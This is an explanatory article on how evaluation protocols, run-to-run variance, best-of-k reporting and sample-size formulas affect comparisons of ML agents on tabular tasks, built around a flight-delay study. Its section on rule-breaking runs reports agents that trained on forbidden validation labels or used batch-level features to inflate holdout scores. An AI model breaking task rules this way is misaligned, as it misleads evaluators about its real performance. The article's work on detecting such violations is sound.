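# Benchmarking machine-learning agents on small tabular datasets: how the protocol affects comparisons

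## How an agent is scored on a small table

A machine-learning agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, write and run code, and deliver a trained model. A user supplies a dataset and names the column to predict. The agent then inspects the columns, builds features, tries several learning algorithms and delivers one model. Researchers compare agents by measuring how well the delivered models predict cases the agents never saw.

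Much of the data people want predictions from comes in small tables of a few hundred or a few thousand rows, such as the patients in one study, the customers of one branch or the samples from one laboratory. Agents are hard to rank on such tables because the gap between two agents' scores is often no larger than the gap between two attempts by the same agent. The winner can therefore depend on the evaluation protocol, meaning the rules for dividing the rows, counting attempts and choosing which score to publish.

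Strictly, a benchmark tests a pairing of one agent program with one language model. The same program can do well with one model and badly with another. A run is one complete, independent attempt by a pairing at one task.

### From 1,000 rows to one number

In an invented example, a table has 1,000 rows, one for each customer of a bank. Each row holds twenty facts about the customer and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". Before any agent starts, the evaluator shuffles the rows and divides them into three sets. Models may learn from the 600 rows in the training set. The agent uses the 200 rows in the validation set to compare candidate models as it works. The evaluator keeps the last 200 rows, called the holdout, and uses them only to score what the agent delivers. Some papers call the holdout the test set or the private set. A fixed split is a division that stays the same for every method and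 every run.

The split also determines label access: which labelled rows a method can see and what it may do with them. In this example, the agent sees 800 labels but may train on only 600 and use the other 200 only for comparison. Some other protocols let the agent retrain on all 800 at the end, while others hide the validation labels and return only a score.

Suppose the agent trains ten candidate models: a logistic regression, some random forests, and several sets of boosted trees with different settings. The best one gets 167 of the 200 validation rows right, an accuracy of 0.835, so the agent delivers it. The evaluator then applies it to the holdout, where it gets 162 of 200 rows right, so the run scores 0.81. Many benchmarks would instead use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). This example uses accuracy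 because the arithmetic is easier, but the same reasoning applies to AUC.

Real benchmarks follow the same outline. For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret even after a competition closes, so in those cases the team held out part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set. Agents could check with a local server whether their submission file was valid, but the server returned no score, so they couldn't use it as a second validation set.

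Some runs produce nothing to score because the code crashed, time ran out, or the output file was malformed. The success rate is the share of runs that produce something the evaluator can score. Other runs produce a good model but break the rules, for instance by training on the validation labels when the task forbids it. A run is compliant if its delivered code obeys the task's rules about data and labels.

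### How far off 0.81 can be

The delivered model has some true accuracy, the share it would get right among all the customers who might have been in the table. The holdout only estimates it. Each row is a right-or-wrong draw, so the standard error, the typical size of the miss, follows from the binomial distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

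where p is the observed accuracy and n the number of rows. With p = 0.81 and n = 200 this comes to about 0.028. The usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from roughly 0.76 to 0.86.

The uncertainty is much larger with a smaller table. If the whole dataset has 300 rows and the evaluator holds out 15 percent, the holdout has 45. A model that gets 36 of them right scores 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.06, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.68 to 0.92. This interval is rough because the normal approximation is less accurate with so few rows. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of holdout rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows.

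The formula is crude but works reasonably well. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that it roughly matched the spread they got by repeatedly redrawing the data in three classification tasks. But the formula assumes that rows are independent. If one patient contributes several rows, the holdout contains less information than the same number of independent rows would. Miller found that correcting for this kind of dependence roughly tripled the standard error on one language-model test where many questions share one passage of text.

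### Selecting a model and estimating its quality

In the invented run, the same model scored 0.835 on the validation set and 0.81 on the holdout. Both sets have 200 rows and came from the same shuffle, but the agent chose this model because its validation score was the highest of ten. That score partly reflects a better model and partly luck with those particular 200 customers. The agent did not use the holdout to choose the model, so there is no reason to expect the same luck there.

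Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, distinguish between using a validation score to select a model and using it to estimate the model's quality. A score is good enough for selection if it puts the candidates in about the right order, even if it is too high for all of them. Variance hurts selection because noise can give the wrong candidate the highest score. To estimate quality, the score must be right on average, and a score that has already been maximised is not.

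To show the harm variance can do, they used artificial data for which they could compute the true error. They kept one training set of 256 cases, drew 100 different validation sets, and tuned a classifier on each. With validation sets of 64 cases, the tuned models ranged from badly underfitted to badly overfitted. With validation sets of 256 cases, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones. An agent working on a small table is closer to the 64-case situation, and it may compare far more than ten candidates.

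### Why a second run gives a different score

Three things can change between one score and the next, and a protocol can hold some of them fixed.

An agent's score depends partly on how the table is split. A different shuffle would have changed which rows the agent trained on, which it used for model selection and which the evaluator tested it on. Cawley and Talbot compared two standard classifiers on 100 different partitions of one dataset, each with 400 training rows and 4,900 test rows. One classifier won on 64 partitions and the other on 36. Someone who used only one of these partitions, picked at random, would have had a 36% chance of favoring the classifier that won less often, though the average difference between the two was too small to be statistically significant.

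The agent's own choices also vary between runs, because a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random. One run on the bank table might compute the ratio of debt to income early on and base the rest of its work on it, while another might never try it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts by coding agents at software repair tasks. Runs with the same setup diverged, often within the first few percent of the text, and small differences grew into different solution strategies. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model always pick the most likely next piece, did not make the runs identical, because rounding, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests still introduced differences.

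The last of the three sources of variation, and often the smallest, is retraining. Fitting the same delivered code twice to the same rows can give two slightly different models, because many algorithms start from random values or visit the rows in random order. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, refitted delivered models of flight delays and reproduced the recorded AUC to within about 0.0002, while whole runs of one pairing typically differed by about 0.01. They used boosted trees on 100,000 training rows. A neural network trained on 600 rows would probably vary more between refits.

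Bouthillier and colleagues compared several of these sources of variation on five tasks, varying each one 200 times while holding the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variance in the scores. Restarting the training from new random weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the search for good settings caused about as much as restarting. Their tasks were mostly images and text, so the proportions may well differ on tables. The search also used a fixed algorithm and a fixed set of settings, which leaves much less room for variation than an agent has.

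### What more runs can do

Suppose the split stays fixed and the same pairing makes R runs. The score of run r is then

score = μ + h + a,

where μ is the accuracy the pairing would average over endless runs and endless holdout rows. The offset h arises because these 200 customers happen to be a little easier or harder than customers in general. Every run meets the same 200, so h is the same each time. The departure a belongs to the individual run. Averaging R runs averages the departures and leaves h alone, so

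variance of the average = (run variance / R) + holdout variance.

More runs shrink the run term but not the holdout term, because a thousand runs scored on the same 200 customers still sample only 200 customers from the wider population.

Say the run-to-run standard deviation, the spread of holdout scores across repeated runs of one pairing, is 0.015, and the holdout contributes 0.028.

| Runs averaged | Standard error of the average |
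|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.028 |

After three runs there is hardly anything left to gain. (The binomial 0.028 is slightly too large for the shared offset, since it also contains some variation that differs between runs. When the runs' models mostly fail on the same customers, the discrepancy is small.)

The same split into two parts turns up in neighbouring fields. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise, from a model answering one question differently each time, and data noise, from the choice of questions. Language-model tests have an advantage that tables lack, in that each question can draw a fresh, independent answer. On a table one run delivers one model, and that model's quirks affect all 200 rows together. Bouthillier and colleagues arrive at a formula for k repeated trainings that share some fixed choice:

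V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV,

where V is the variance of one score and ρ the correlation that the shared choice creates between scores. They had fixed tuning settings in mind. Put a fixed holdout in their place, with ρ as the holdout's share of the total variance, and this reduces to the sum above.

In their measurements, repeating a training up to 100 times with new random weights was at most about as informative as two full repetitions in which everything varied, including the tuning. However, 100 full repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours when the tuning was done only once.

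Whether the holdout term matters depends on the claim. Wang points out that someone who cares only about one specific set of questions can ignore data noise. An evaluator who says that a pairing averages 0.81 on these 200 rows needs only the run term. If the claim is about the bank's customers, both terms count. Scoring more rows reduces the holdout term, but on a table of 1,000 those rows have to come out of training or validation. The alternative is to repeat the evaluation over several random splits, with fresh runs for each, since an agent that has seen a row's label can't treat it as unseen later.

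### Two methods on the same rows

Comparing two methods on the same holdout is more reliable than scoring one method alone. If the holdout is easy, both scores rise, and the advantage cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Wang compares this to school exams. A student who scores 60 percent on last year's paper may have had easier questions than one who scores 50 percent on this year's. If both sat the same paper, the ten-point gap would be better evidence of a difference in ability.

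In symbols, as Miller sets it out, the variance of the difference between A and B is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is positive whenever the two methods tend to find the same rows hard. Statisticians call this a paired comparison, a term that has no connection with pairings of program and model.

Suppose model A gets 162 of the 200 holdout rows right and model B gets 156, a difference in accuracy of 0.03. If each had been scored on its own separate 200 rows, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.040. When both are scored on the same rows, only the rows where exactly one model is right affect the difference. If A alone is right on 12 rows and B alone on 6, the standard error falls to about 0.021. This calculation only requires keeping the row-by-row predictions. The difference is still only 1.4 standard errors, which is not enough to call A better.

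The comparison so far is between two delivered models. For two pairings with R runs each, the variance of the difference between their average scores is the sum of their run variances divided by R, plus the holdout variance that remains when both are scored on the same rows. Once sharing the rows has made the holdout term small, the run term makes up more of the total, so further runs become more useful.

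Wang gives figures for a test of 164 programming problems, about the size of the invented holdout. When two language models answered separate problems, once each, their scores had to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the conventional 5 percent significance level. When both models answered the same problems, the required difference fell to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem reduced it further, to between 2 and 4.

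### The best of several runs

Some papers report an average over runs and others the best run. The best-of-k score is either the highest score among k runs or the score of the run that a stated rule picked out of k. The highest of several draws tends to lie above the average even when nothing distinguishes the draws except chance. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is

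μ + c(k) · σ, with c(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of x. This is the top-rank case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The values of c(k) follow from the expected distance between the highest and lowest draw, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* lists as 1.693, 2.326 and 3.078 standard deviations for 3, 5 and 10 draws. The bell curve is symmetric, so half of each distance lies above the mean: about 0.85, 1.16 and 1.54.

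If a pairing has an average accuracy of 0.80 with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.015, its best of three runs will average about 0.813, its best of five 0.817 and its best of ten 0.823. A paper that reports the best of ten will therefore, on average, give the same pairing a score more than two points higher than a paper that reports the average. This gap grows with the standard deviation, so under a best-of-k rule an erratic pairing can score higher than a steadier one with the same average.

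A user can reasonably pick the best of several runs if the choice is based on the validation set. Even if all ten runs produced models with a true accuracy of 0.80, their holdout scores would vary. If any two models disagreed on 18 of the 200 rows, chance differences in the rows alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.015, and reporting the highest holdout score would give 0.823. If the evaluator reports the holdout score of the run with the highest validation score, the expected result is 0.80, which is correct. When the runs differ in quality and their validation and holdout scores have a correlation of ρ, selecting on validation raises the expected holdout score by ρ · c(k) · σ (again assuming normal distributions).

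The same arithmetic explains the drop from 0.835 to 0.81 within the single run. If ten equally good candidates had validation scores with independent standard errors of 0.028, the highest score would be about 0.043 above that candidate's true accuracy. The actual inflation is smaller because candidates trained on the same 600 rows make many of the same mistakes.

Another drawback of publishing only the best run is that the score tends to rise as the researcher makes more runs. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) proposes reporting the expected best score from a fixed number of runs, n, estimated from all the runs available. *Show Your Work* (2019) does much the same for tuning and plots the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. The curve starts at the average score, for one setting, and rises towards the best score observed.

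Estimating the expected best of k runs doesn't require normally distributed scores. The estimate is a weighted average of the m observed scores, where the weight of the i-th lowest is the probability that it is the highest of k random draws with replacement, (i/m)^k − ((i − 1)/m)^k. Five runs at 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 have a mean of 0.80 and an expected best of three of 0.812. This is slightly below what the normal formula gives, because the estimate can't exceed the best observed score.

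### Where the concern came from

Two papers set out the problem in roughly its present form well before there were agents to compare. In 2010, Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers on thirteen benchmark datasets, most of them small. The heart disease dataset had 170 training rows and 100 test rows. When they tuned the classifiers afresh on every partition, the error rates on that dataset were 16.67, 16.73 and 16.81 percent, practically a tie. A popular shortcut was to tune on only the first five partitions and use the median settings everywhere. The shortcut lowered the second classifier's error rate from 16.73 to 15.72 percent, a change about seven times the gap between the best and worst of the three. Across all thirteen datasets, that classifier scored with the shortcut was significantly better, by a standard test, than the other two scored without it.

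Bouthillier and colleagues studied benchmark variance in 2021, when repeating deep learning experiments took a lot of compute and many papers reported very few training runs. They found that the variance in their case studies was about as large as the typical published improvement. In simulations based on those measurements, comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10 percent of the time and missed about 75 percent of the improvements that were real and large enough to matter. They recommended varying as many sources of variation as possible between repetitions, including the tuning. An agent's tuning also includes choosing the features, the algorithm and when to stop, and the agent makes all of these choices again in every new run.

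## One flight-delay task run hundreds of times: how many runs a comparison needs

Most agent benchmarks run many tasks a few times each. In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead ran agents 584 times on a single tabular prediction task. This let them measure how much results vary across identical runs and estimate how many runs an evaluator needs to tell two pairings apart. The holdout alone had a million rows, so the holdout error that dominated the bank example nearly disappears here, and nearly all the remaining variation comes from the runs.

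### The task and the three studies

The agent has to predict whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight fields such as the carrier, the route and the departure time. It starts with a working script that trains a model with XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, and edits the script to improve the predictions. The starting script scores an AUC of 0.7148 on the holdout.

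Every run used the same fixed split. Agents trained on 100,000 flights from 2005 and compared candidates on a labelled validation set of 100,000 flights from 2006, which the paper calls the evaluation set. The holdout was a million other flights from 2006. A further million from 2007 were not used until the main analysis was finished. Half the flights in every set were late, a much higher share than in real life. The departure time in the data was the actual one, although the task description called it the scheduled time. The AUCs therefore overstate how well anyone could forecast a delay, but all the agents had the same data, so comparisons between them are still valid.

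In each run, the agent could make up to 40 counted experiments of up to 120 seconds each, within a total of 18,000 CPU seconds, or five hours on one processor core. It could change anything in the script as long as it trained only on the training set. It could use the validation labels to score candidates and to decide when to stop adding trees. Any statistic used in a feature had to be computed from the training data alone. At the end, the evaluators reran the agent's final script and scored it on the holdout.

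| Study | Agent programs | Models | Runs per pairing | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | six | six hosted models, plus an unfinished seventh | 3 | 116 |
| 2 | pi, OpenCode, Hermes | GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 312 |
| 3 | pi, OpenCode, Hermes | GLM-5.3 | 52 | 156 |

All the models were open-weight, so anyone can download them, but the researchers used them through hosted services. Study 1 also included Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw. Study 2 used the three programs with the best averages on one of the two services in Study 1, and Study 3 ran the same three with a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash.

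### How far identical runs spread

Study 2 gives the clearest picture. These are the holdout AUCs of its compliant runs:

| Pairing | Compliant runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
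| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

The best and worst pairings have means 0.0095 apart. The median run-to-run standard deviation is 0.0107, so a typical run differs from its pairing's mean by about as much as those two means differ from each other. Very little of this variation comes from the holdout, because its million rows give a standard error of 0.0005.

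The six pairings differ in their true averages, but a few runs will rarely be enough to detect the differences. Each mean of about 50 runs has a standard error near 0.0015, so if all six pairings had the same true average, the highest and lowest means would typically be about 0.004 apart. The observed spread is more than twice that.

It is harder to explain why identical runs score so differently. Within each pairing, runs that used more of the CPU allowance tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the allowance still made all 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less computation. Forcing a run to use more CPU might not raise its score, because an agent may keep searching, and so use more CPU, when its search is already going well.

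*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes four runs of one agent on each of six scientific modelling problems. Where the improvement came from ordinary engineering, the runs reproduced it closely. On one problem, PFDelta, the gain depended on a less obvious idea, a different way of writing the training objective, and only two of the four runs found it. The run-to-run standard deviation therefore depends partly on the task, and the value of 0.0107 applies to flight delays under this budget.

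### How often a short comparison picks the wrong winner

Suppose an evaluator runs two programs three times each on the same model and compares the averages. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked every possible draw of three compliant runs from each pairing in Study 2. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of the draws, depending on which two programs were compared, where a coin toss would give 50 percent.

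The normal approximation reproduces these figures and extends them to other numbers of runs. If the true gap is d and the two pairings have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of √((s₁² + s₂²)/n). The chance of the wrong order is the area of the bell curve more than d/SE below its centre. For two comparisons on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash it comes to this:

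| Runs of each | pi against OpenCode (gap 0.0053) | pi against Hermes (gap 0.0015) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 46% |
| 3 | 28% | 44% |
| 10 | 14% | 39% |
| 30 | 3% | 31% |
| 66 | 0.3% | 23% |

Study 1 ran each of six programs three times with each of six models. For each model, the researchers divided the gap between the best and worst program's average by the typical gap between one program's best and worst run. If the six programs were equally good, this ratio would be about 0.9. It was between 1.0 and 1.3 for four of the models. For the other two it was 1.9 and 3.0, and in each case a single program that had used little of its compute budget accounted for the gap. Three runs were enough to show that a program had gone badly wrong with a particular model, but not to rank the others.

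### Sixteen s squared over d squared

Before calculating how many runs a comparison needs, an evaluator has to choose acceptable error rates. Usually, the test should declare a difference only 5 percent of the time when the pairings are really equal, and it should detect a true difference of d 80 percent of the time, which is called 80 percent power.

With n runs of each pairing and a common standard deviation s, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). The test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So

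d = (1.96 + 0.84) · s · √(2/n),

and solving for n gives

n = 2 · 2.80² · s²/d² ≈ 16 s²/d².

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended that drug-trial statisticians memorise this version, because they often have no tables at hand when someone asks how many patients a study needs. For 90 percent power the 16 becomes 21, and for 95 percent it becomes 26. The formula slightly underestimates n when n is small. A t-test has to estimate s from the same data, so its power is 76 percent when the formula gives 10 per group and 72 percent when it gives 6.

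With s = 0.0107, the widest gap among the six pairings, 0.0095, needs

16 × (0.0107/0.0095)² ≈ 20 runs of each.

That gap is between runs that differ in both program and model. The widest gap between two programs on the same model is 0.0053, and detecting it takes about 66 runs of each, or 86 for 90 percent power. Detecting the gap of 0.0015 between pi and Hermes would take more than 800 runs of each. Because n grows with the square of s/d, halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

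Even the 52 runs per pairing in Study 2 fall a little short of the 66. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also point out that they picked these gaps after seeing the data, and the widest of several observed gaps tends to be wider than the true gap. An evaluator planning a comparison would do better to calculate the number of runs from the smallest difference that would change a decision.

Reaching 80 percent power also takes more runs than getting the order right. If the true gap is 0.0053, about 24 runs of each program would put pi ahead of OpenCode 95 percent of the time. A team choosing between two programs, with little to lose from a wrong choice, could reasonably stop there or earlier. Claiming in a paper that one program is better requires the larger number of runs needed for 80 percent power.

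### When each run covers hundreds of tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues found the same problem in a benchmark with many tasks, SWE-bench Verified. It contains 500 software faults from real projects, and automated tests decide whether the agent has fixed each one. The team ran twelve configurations (three models, each in two agent programs at two temperature settings) ten times each on the whole set. They measured each run's pass rate, the percentage of the 500 faults that it fixed. A configuration's highest and lowest pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

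The lowest-to-highest range grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviations are easier to compare with those of the flight study. They were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Even an average over 500 tasks can vary this much, because each task is a pass or a fail. If every task had the same 34 percent chance of success, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 2.1 points. One configuration with a pass rate of about 34 percent had a lower standard deviation, 1.5 points, as one would expect if an agent nearly always fixes some faults and almost never fixes others.

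Their formula for the number of runs is the one above without the rounding. These are the numbers of runs per configuration for 80 percent power:

| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest entries apply only if the evaluator already knows the standard deviation, which can't be estimated from one run of each configuration. The entries for 1 and 2 points matter more in practice because improvements of 2 or 3 points are common in papers that report a single run.

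Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation, and in one of the two programs it lowered the average pass rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4 percent at the recommended setting to 20.4 percent.

Running many tasks a few times each can still produce a stable ranking if the models' scores are far enough apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports three rounds with eight models on tasks that involve speeding up programs. One model's reward on one task varied by 7 to 13 points on average from run to run, but the overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. The same models came first, second and last in every round. First and second were about six points apart, as were last and second to last. The models that swapped places had averages within three points of each other, and third and fourth were only 0.6 apart. A DeepSeek 4.1 Flash model finished ahead of GLM-5.3 Flash in all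 three rounds.

A benchmark of many tasks estimates how well a pairing performs across a kind of work, while 52 runs on one table show what someone with that table can expect, so neither design can replace the other.

### Choosing one good model from a few attempts

Finding a good model for the flight data is easier than ranking the agents. A user can run one pairing several times, discard any run that broke the rules, and keep the one with the highest validation score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated how well this would have worked, using all the runs in Study 2 and weighting the six pairings equally. The last column shows the gain expected if scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.0107.

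| Attempts | Median holdout AUC of the kept model | Gain over one attempt | Normal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | | |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.0081 | 0.0088 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.0114 | 0.0121 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.0136 | 0.0160 |

(The paper reports medians, so the normal figures here use the median of the highest of k draws, which for three draws lies 0.82 standard deviations above the centre. The expected value, at 0.85, would give 0.0091.)

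The observed gains are smaller than a normal distribution would predict, and the shortfall is largest at ten attempts. The scores have a shorter upper tail than lower tail. For a single attempt, the 95th percentile is 0.0175 above the median and the 5th percentile is 0.0192 below it. There seems to be a limit to how well these agents can score with eight columns, and many ways to score below it. Extra attempts therefore help most by protecting against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

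Selection works this well because the validation set is large. With 100,000 rows, the standard error of a validation AUC is about 0.0015, a seventh of the spread between runs, so validation scores rank finished models in nearly the right order. Within a pairing, the rank correlation between validation and holdout scores was 0.99. Choosing by holdout score would have given practically the same models.

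Three attempts at this task cost roughly $2 at list prices, excluding the cost of checking the code for violations. The researchers specified the selection rule after scoring the runs, so the result is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

The coding benchmark shows a similar effect. One configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested fixed 34.4 percent of the faults on a first attempt and 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if they can recognise the successful one, which is hard in coding without the benchmark's hidden tests but easy on a table with a large validation set.

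A higher AUC doesn't guarantee a more useful model, though. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two delivered models, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, for a hypothetical team that receives a million cases a month, 1% of them positive. If the team can review 20,000 cases, the first model catches 1,351 positives and the second 1,287. If it can review only 5,000, the first catches 562 and the second 603.

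### The runs that broke the rules

Ten of the 312 runs in Study 2 delivered code that broke the data rules. Five added the labelled validation set to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. Four of these came from Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash. The other five computed features from the batch of rows they had to predict and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. Such a script might count how many flights in the batch leave the same airport on the same day, which a real system predicting one flight at a time could not do.

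These ten runs include the seven highest scores in the study. Excluding all ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 and cuts the best run's gain over the starting script by more than half. An evaluator who drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the one with the highest holdout score would get one of those seven about one time in five.

None of these runs had access to the holdout. Those that trained on validation rows had twice as much training data, half of it from 2006, the same year as the holdout, so their models may really have predicted that year's flights better. Training on those rows still violated the terms of the comparison, because other runs used only 100,000 labelled rows for training.

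The averages change much less. Excluding the ten runs reduces the spread between the six means from 0.0098 to 0.0095 and barely changes the median result of the best of three. The median standard deviation falls further, from 0.0133 to 0.0107. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka conclude that their central comparisons do not depend on the exclusion rule, which is right for the quantities they list. But the order of the programs does depend on it. With every run counted, Hermes has the highest average on both models. With only compliant runs, OpenCode leads on GLM-5.3 Flash and pi leads on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. These margins are so small that they could be noise, but a leaderboard would still rank the programs by them.

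The researchers found the violations by tracing the validation labels and prediction rows through every delivered script, then reading each suspicious case. Flagging any run whose best validation score beats its holdout score by more than 0.03 would have been quicker, but it would have thrown out two compliant runs and missed two that had trained on validation labels. The tracing covered only two kinds of violation, so it could have missed a third. An evaluator can prevent training on validation labels by withholding the labels and returning only scores, and can detect predictions that depend on other rows in the batch by changing those rows and checking whether the prediction changes.

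### A larger model, and which program gains from it

Programs were hard to separate in the first two studies, so Study 3 tested whether the task could detect a change that ought to matter. It replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3. Average AUC across the three programs rose by 0.0091 (95 percent interval 0.0066 to 0.0115). The increase is 7.1 standard errors from zero, so there is little doubt that the larger model did better.

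The gain is also only 0.87 of a run-to-run standard deviation. If a team compares single runs of each model, the smaller model scores higher 28 percent of the time. By the formula, detecting the gain takes about 21 runs of each model. The GLM-5.3 runs came a day after the others, and the hosted service could have changed in between. However, in Study 1 both models ran on the same day, and the gain was similar, at 0.0075.

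GLM-5.3 cost about fifteen times as much per run at list prices. Three attempts with the smaller model, keeping the best compliant one, gave a median AUC of 0.7473, while a single attempt with the larger model gave 0.7482. Three small runs cost about $1.90 and one large run about $9.50, so on this task repeating the cheap model bought nearly all of the upgrade for a fifth of the price. (These prices ignore the discounts that services give for text they have recently processed.)

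The gain was far from even across the programs:

| Program | GLM-5.3 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7513 | 0.0152 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7446 | 0.0067 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7455 | 0.0055 |

On the smaller model, pi has the lowest average of the three programs, but on the larger model it has the highest. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the model depends on the program. Pi gained 0.0097 more than OpenCode from the larger model, a difference of 3.3 standard errors. A test for an interaction across all three programs gives p = 0.002. Study 2 showed a similar reversal between GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

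An interaction combines four averages instead of two, so its variance is 4s²/n, and the same power takes 32 s²/d² runs of each pairing, twice as many as a simple comparison of the same size. For a true interaction of 0.0097, that is about 39 runs in each of the four cells. A benchmark with three runs per pairing has no realistic chance of detecting such an interaction, yet it would still produce a ranking of programs on whichever model it used.

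The evidence for this interaction is weaker than the p-value suggests. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed the pattern only after collecting the data for Study 2, and both comparisons use the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs. If pi did slightly worse by chance in those 52 runs, its gain looks too large in both studies.

Cost also depended on the pairing. In Study 1, one model cost $0.08 a run through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, at list prices. Most of the difference arose because the service could reuse almost all the text pi had already sent, but hardly any of Claude Code's. With another model, the service reused Claude Code's text normally.

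### The same models on flights from 2007

The validation set and the holdout both came from 2006, so an agent that tunes on the validation set should do well on the holdout even if some of what it finds applies only to that year. The researchers therefore retrained all 464 scripts they had been able to score in Studies 2 and 3 and tested them on the million flights from 2007.

| | 2006 holdout | 2007 flights |
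|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting script | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Compliant runs below the starting script (of 446) | 0 | 33 |
| Spread of the six means in Study 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Median run-to-run standard deviation | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gain from the best of three attempts | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |
| pi's gain from it minus OpenCode's | 0.0097 | 0.0023 |

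A third of the improvement on 2006 flights carried over to 2007. The starting script scored slightly better on 2007 than on 2006, so the later year wasn't harder in general. Nobody has tested why the gain shrank, but one plausible reason is that judging 40 experiments on 2006 flights favours changes that suit that year's routes and schedules.

Every difference kept its sign, but the pairings became harder to tell apart. The run-to-run spread fell by less than half, while the spread between the means fell by more than three quarters. So by the formula, detecting the widest gap now takes about 130 runs of each pairing instead of 20. Detecting the larger model's advantage would take 82 runs of each instead of 21. The interaction between pi and OpenCode fell to 1.3 standard errors, which is compatible with no interaction.

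The smaller gain from choosing among three attempts is about the size we should expect. Within a pairing, a run's scores on the two years had a rank correlation of only 0.38, so selecting on 2006 data should raise the 2007 score by roughly 0.38 × 0.85 × 0.0060, or 0.0019. The observed gain was 0.0022. The rule-breaking runs remained near the top, with seven of the ten highest 2007 scores in Study 2. For those that had trained on the validation set, this fits the idea that the newer data helped.

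A random split of one table can't reveal this kind of loss, because the holdout comes from the same period as the rest of the data. If the model will be used to predict next year's cases, holding back the latest rows gives a more realistic test.

### The same comparison with 300 holdout rows

Few small tables come with anything like a million spare rows, so the next step is to put the holdout error back. The standard error of an AUC depends on the number of positive and negative rows separately. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, review several formulas for it, including a popular one by Hanley and McNeil. Leaving out a small correction for ties and sample size, its variance is

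[ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀),

where A is the AUC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative rows, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random positive rows both rank above one random negative row, and Q₂ the chance that one positive row ranks above two negatives. These terms are there because each row takes part in many comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent.

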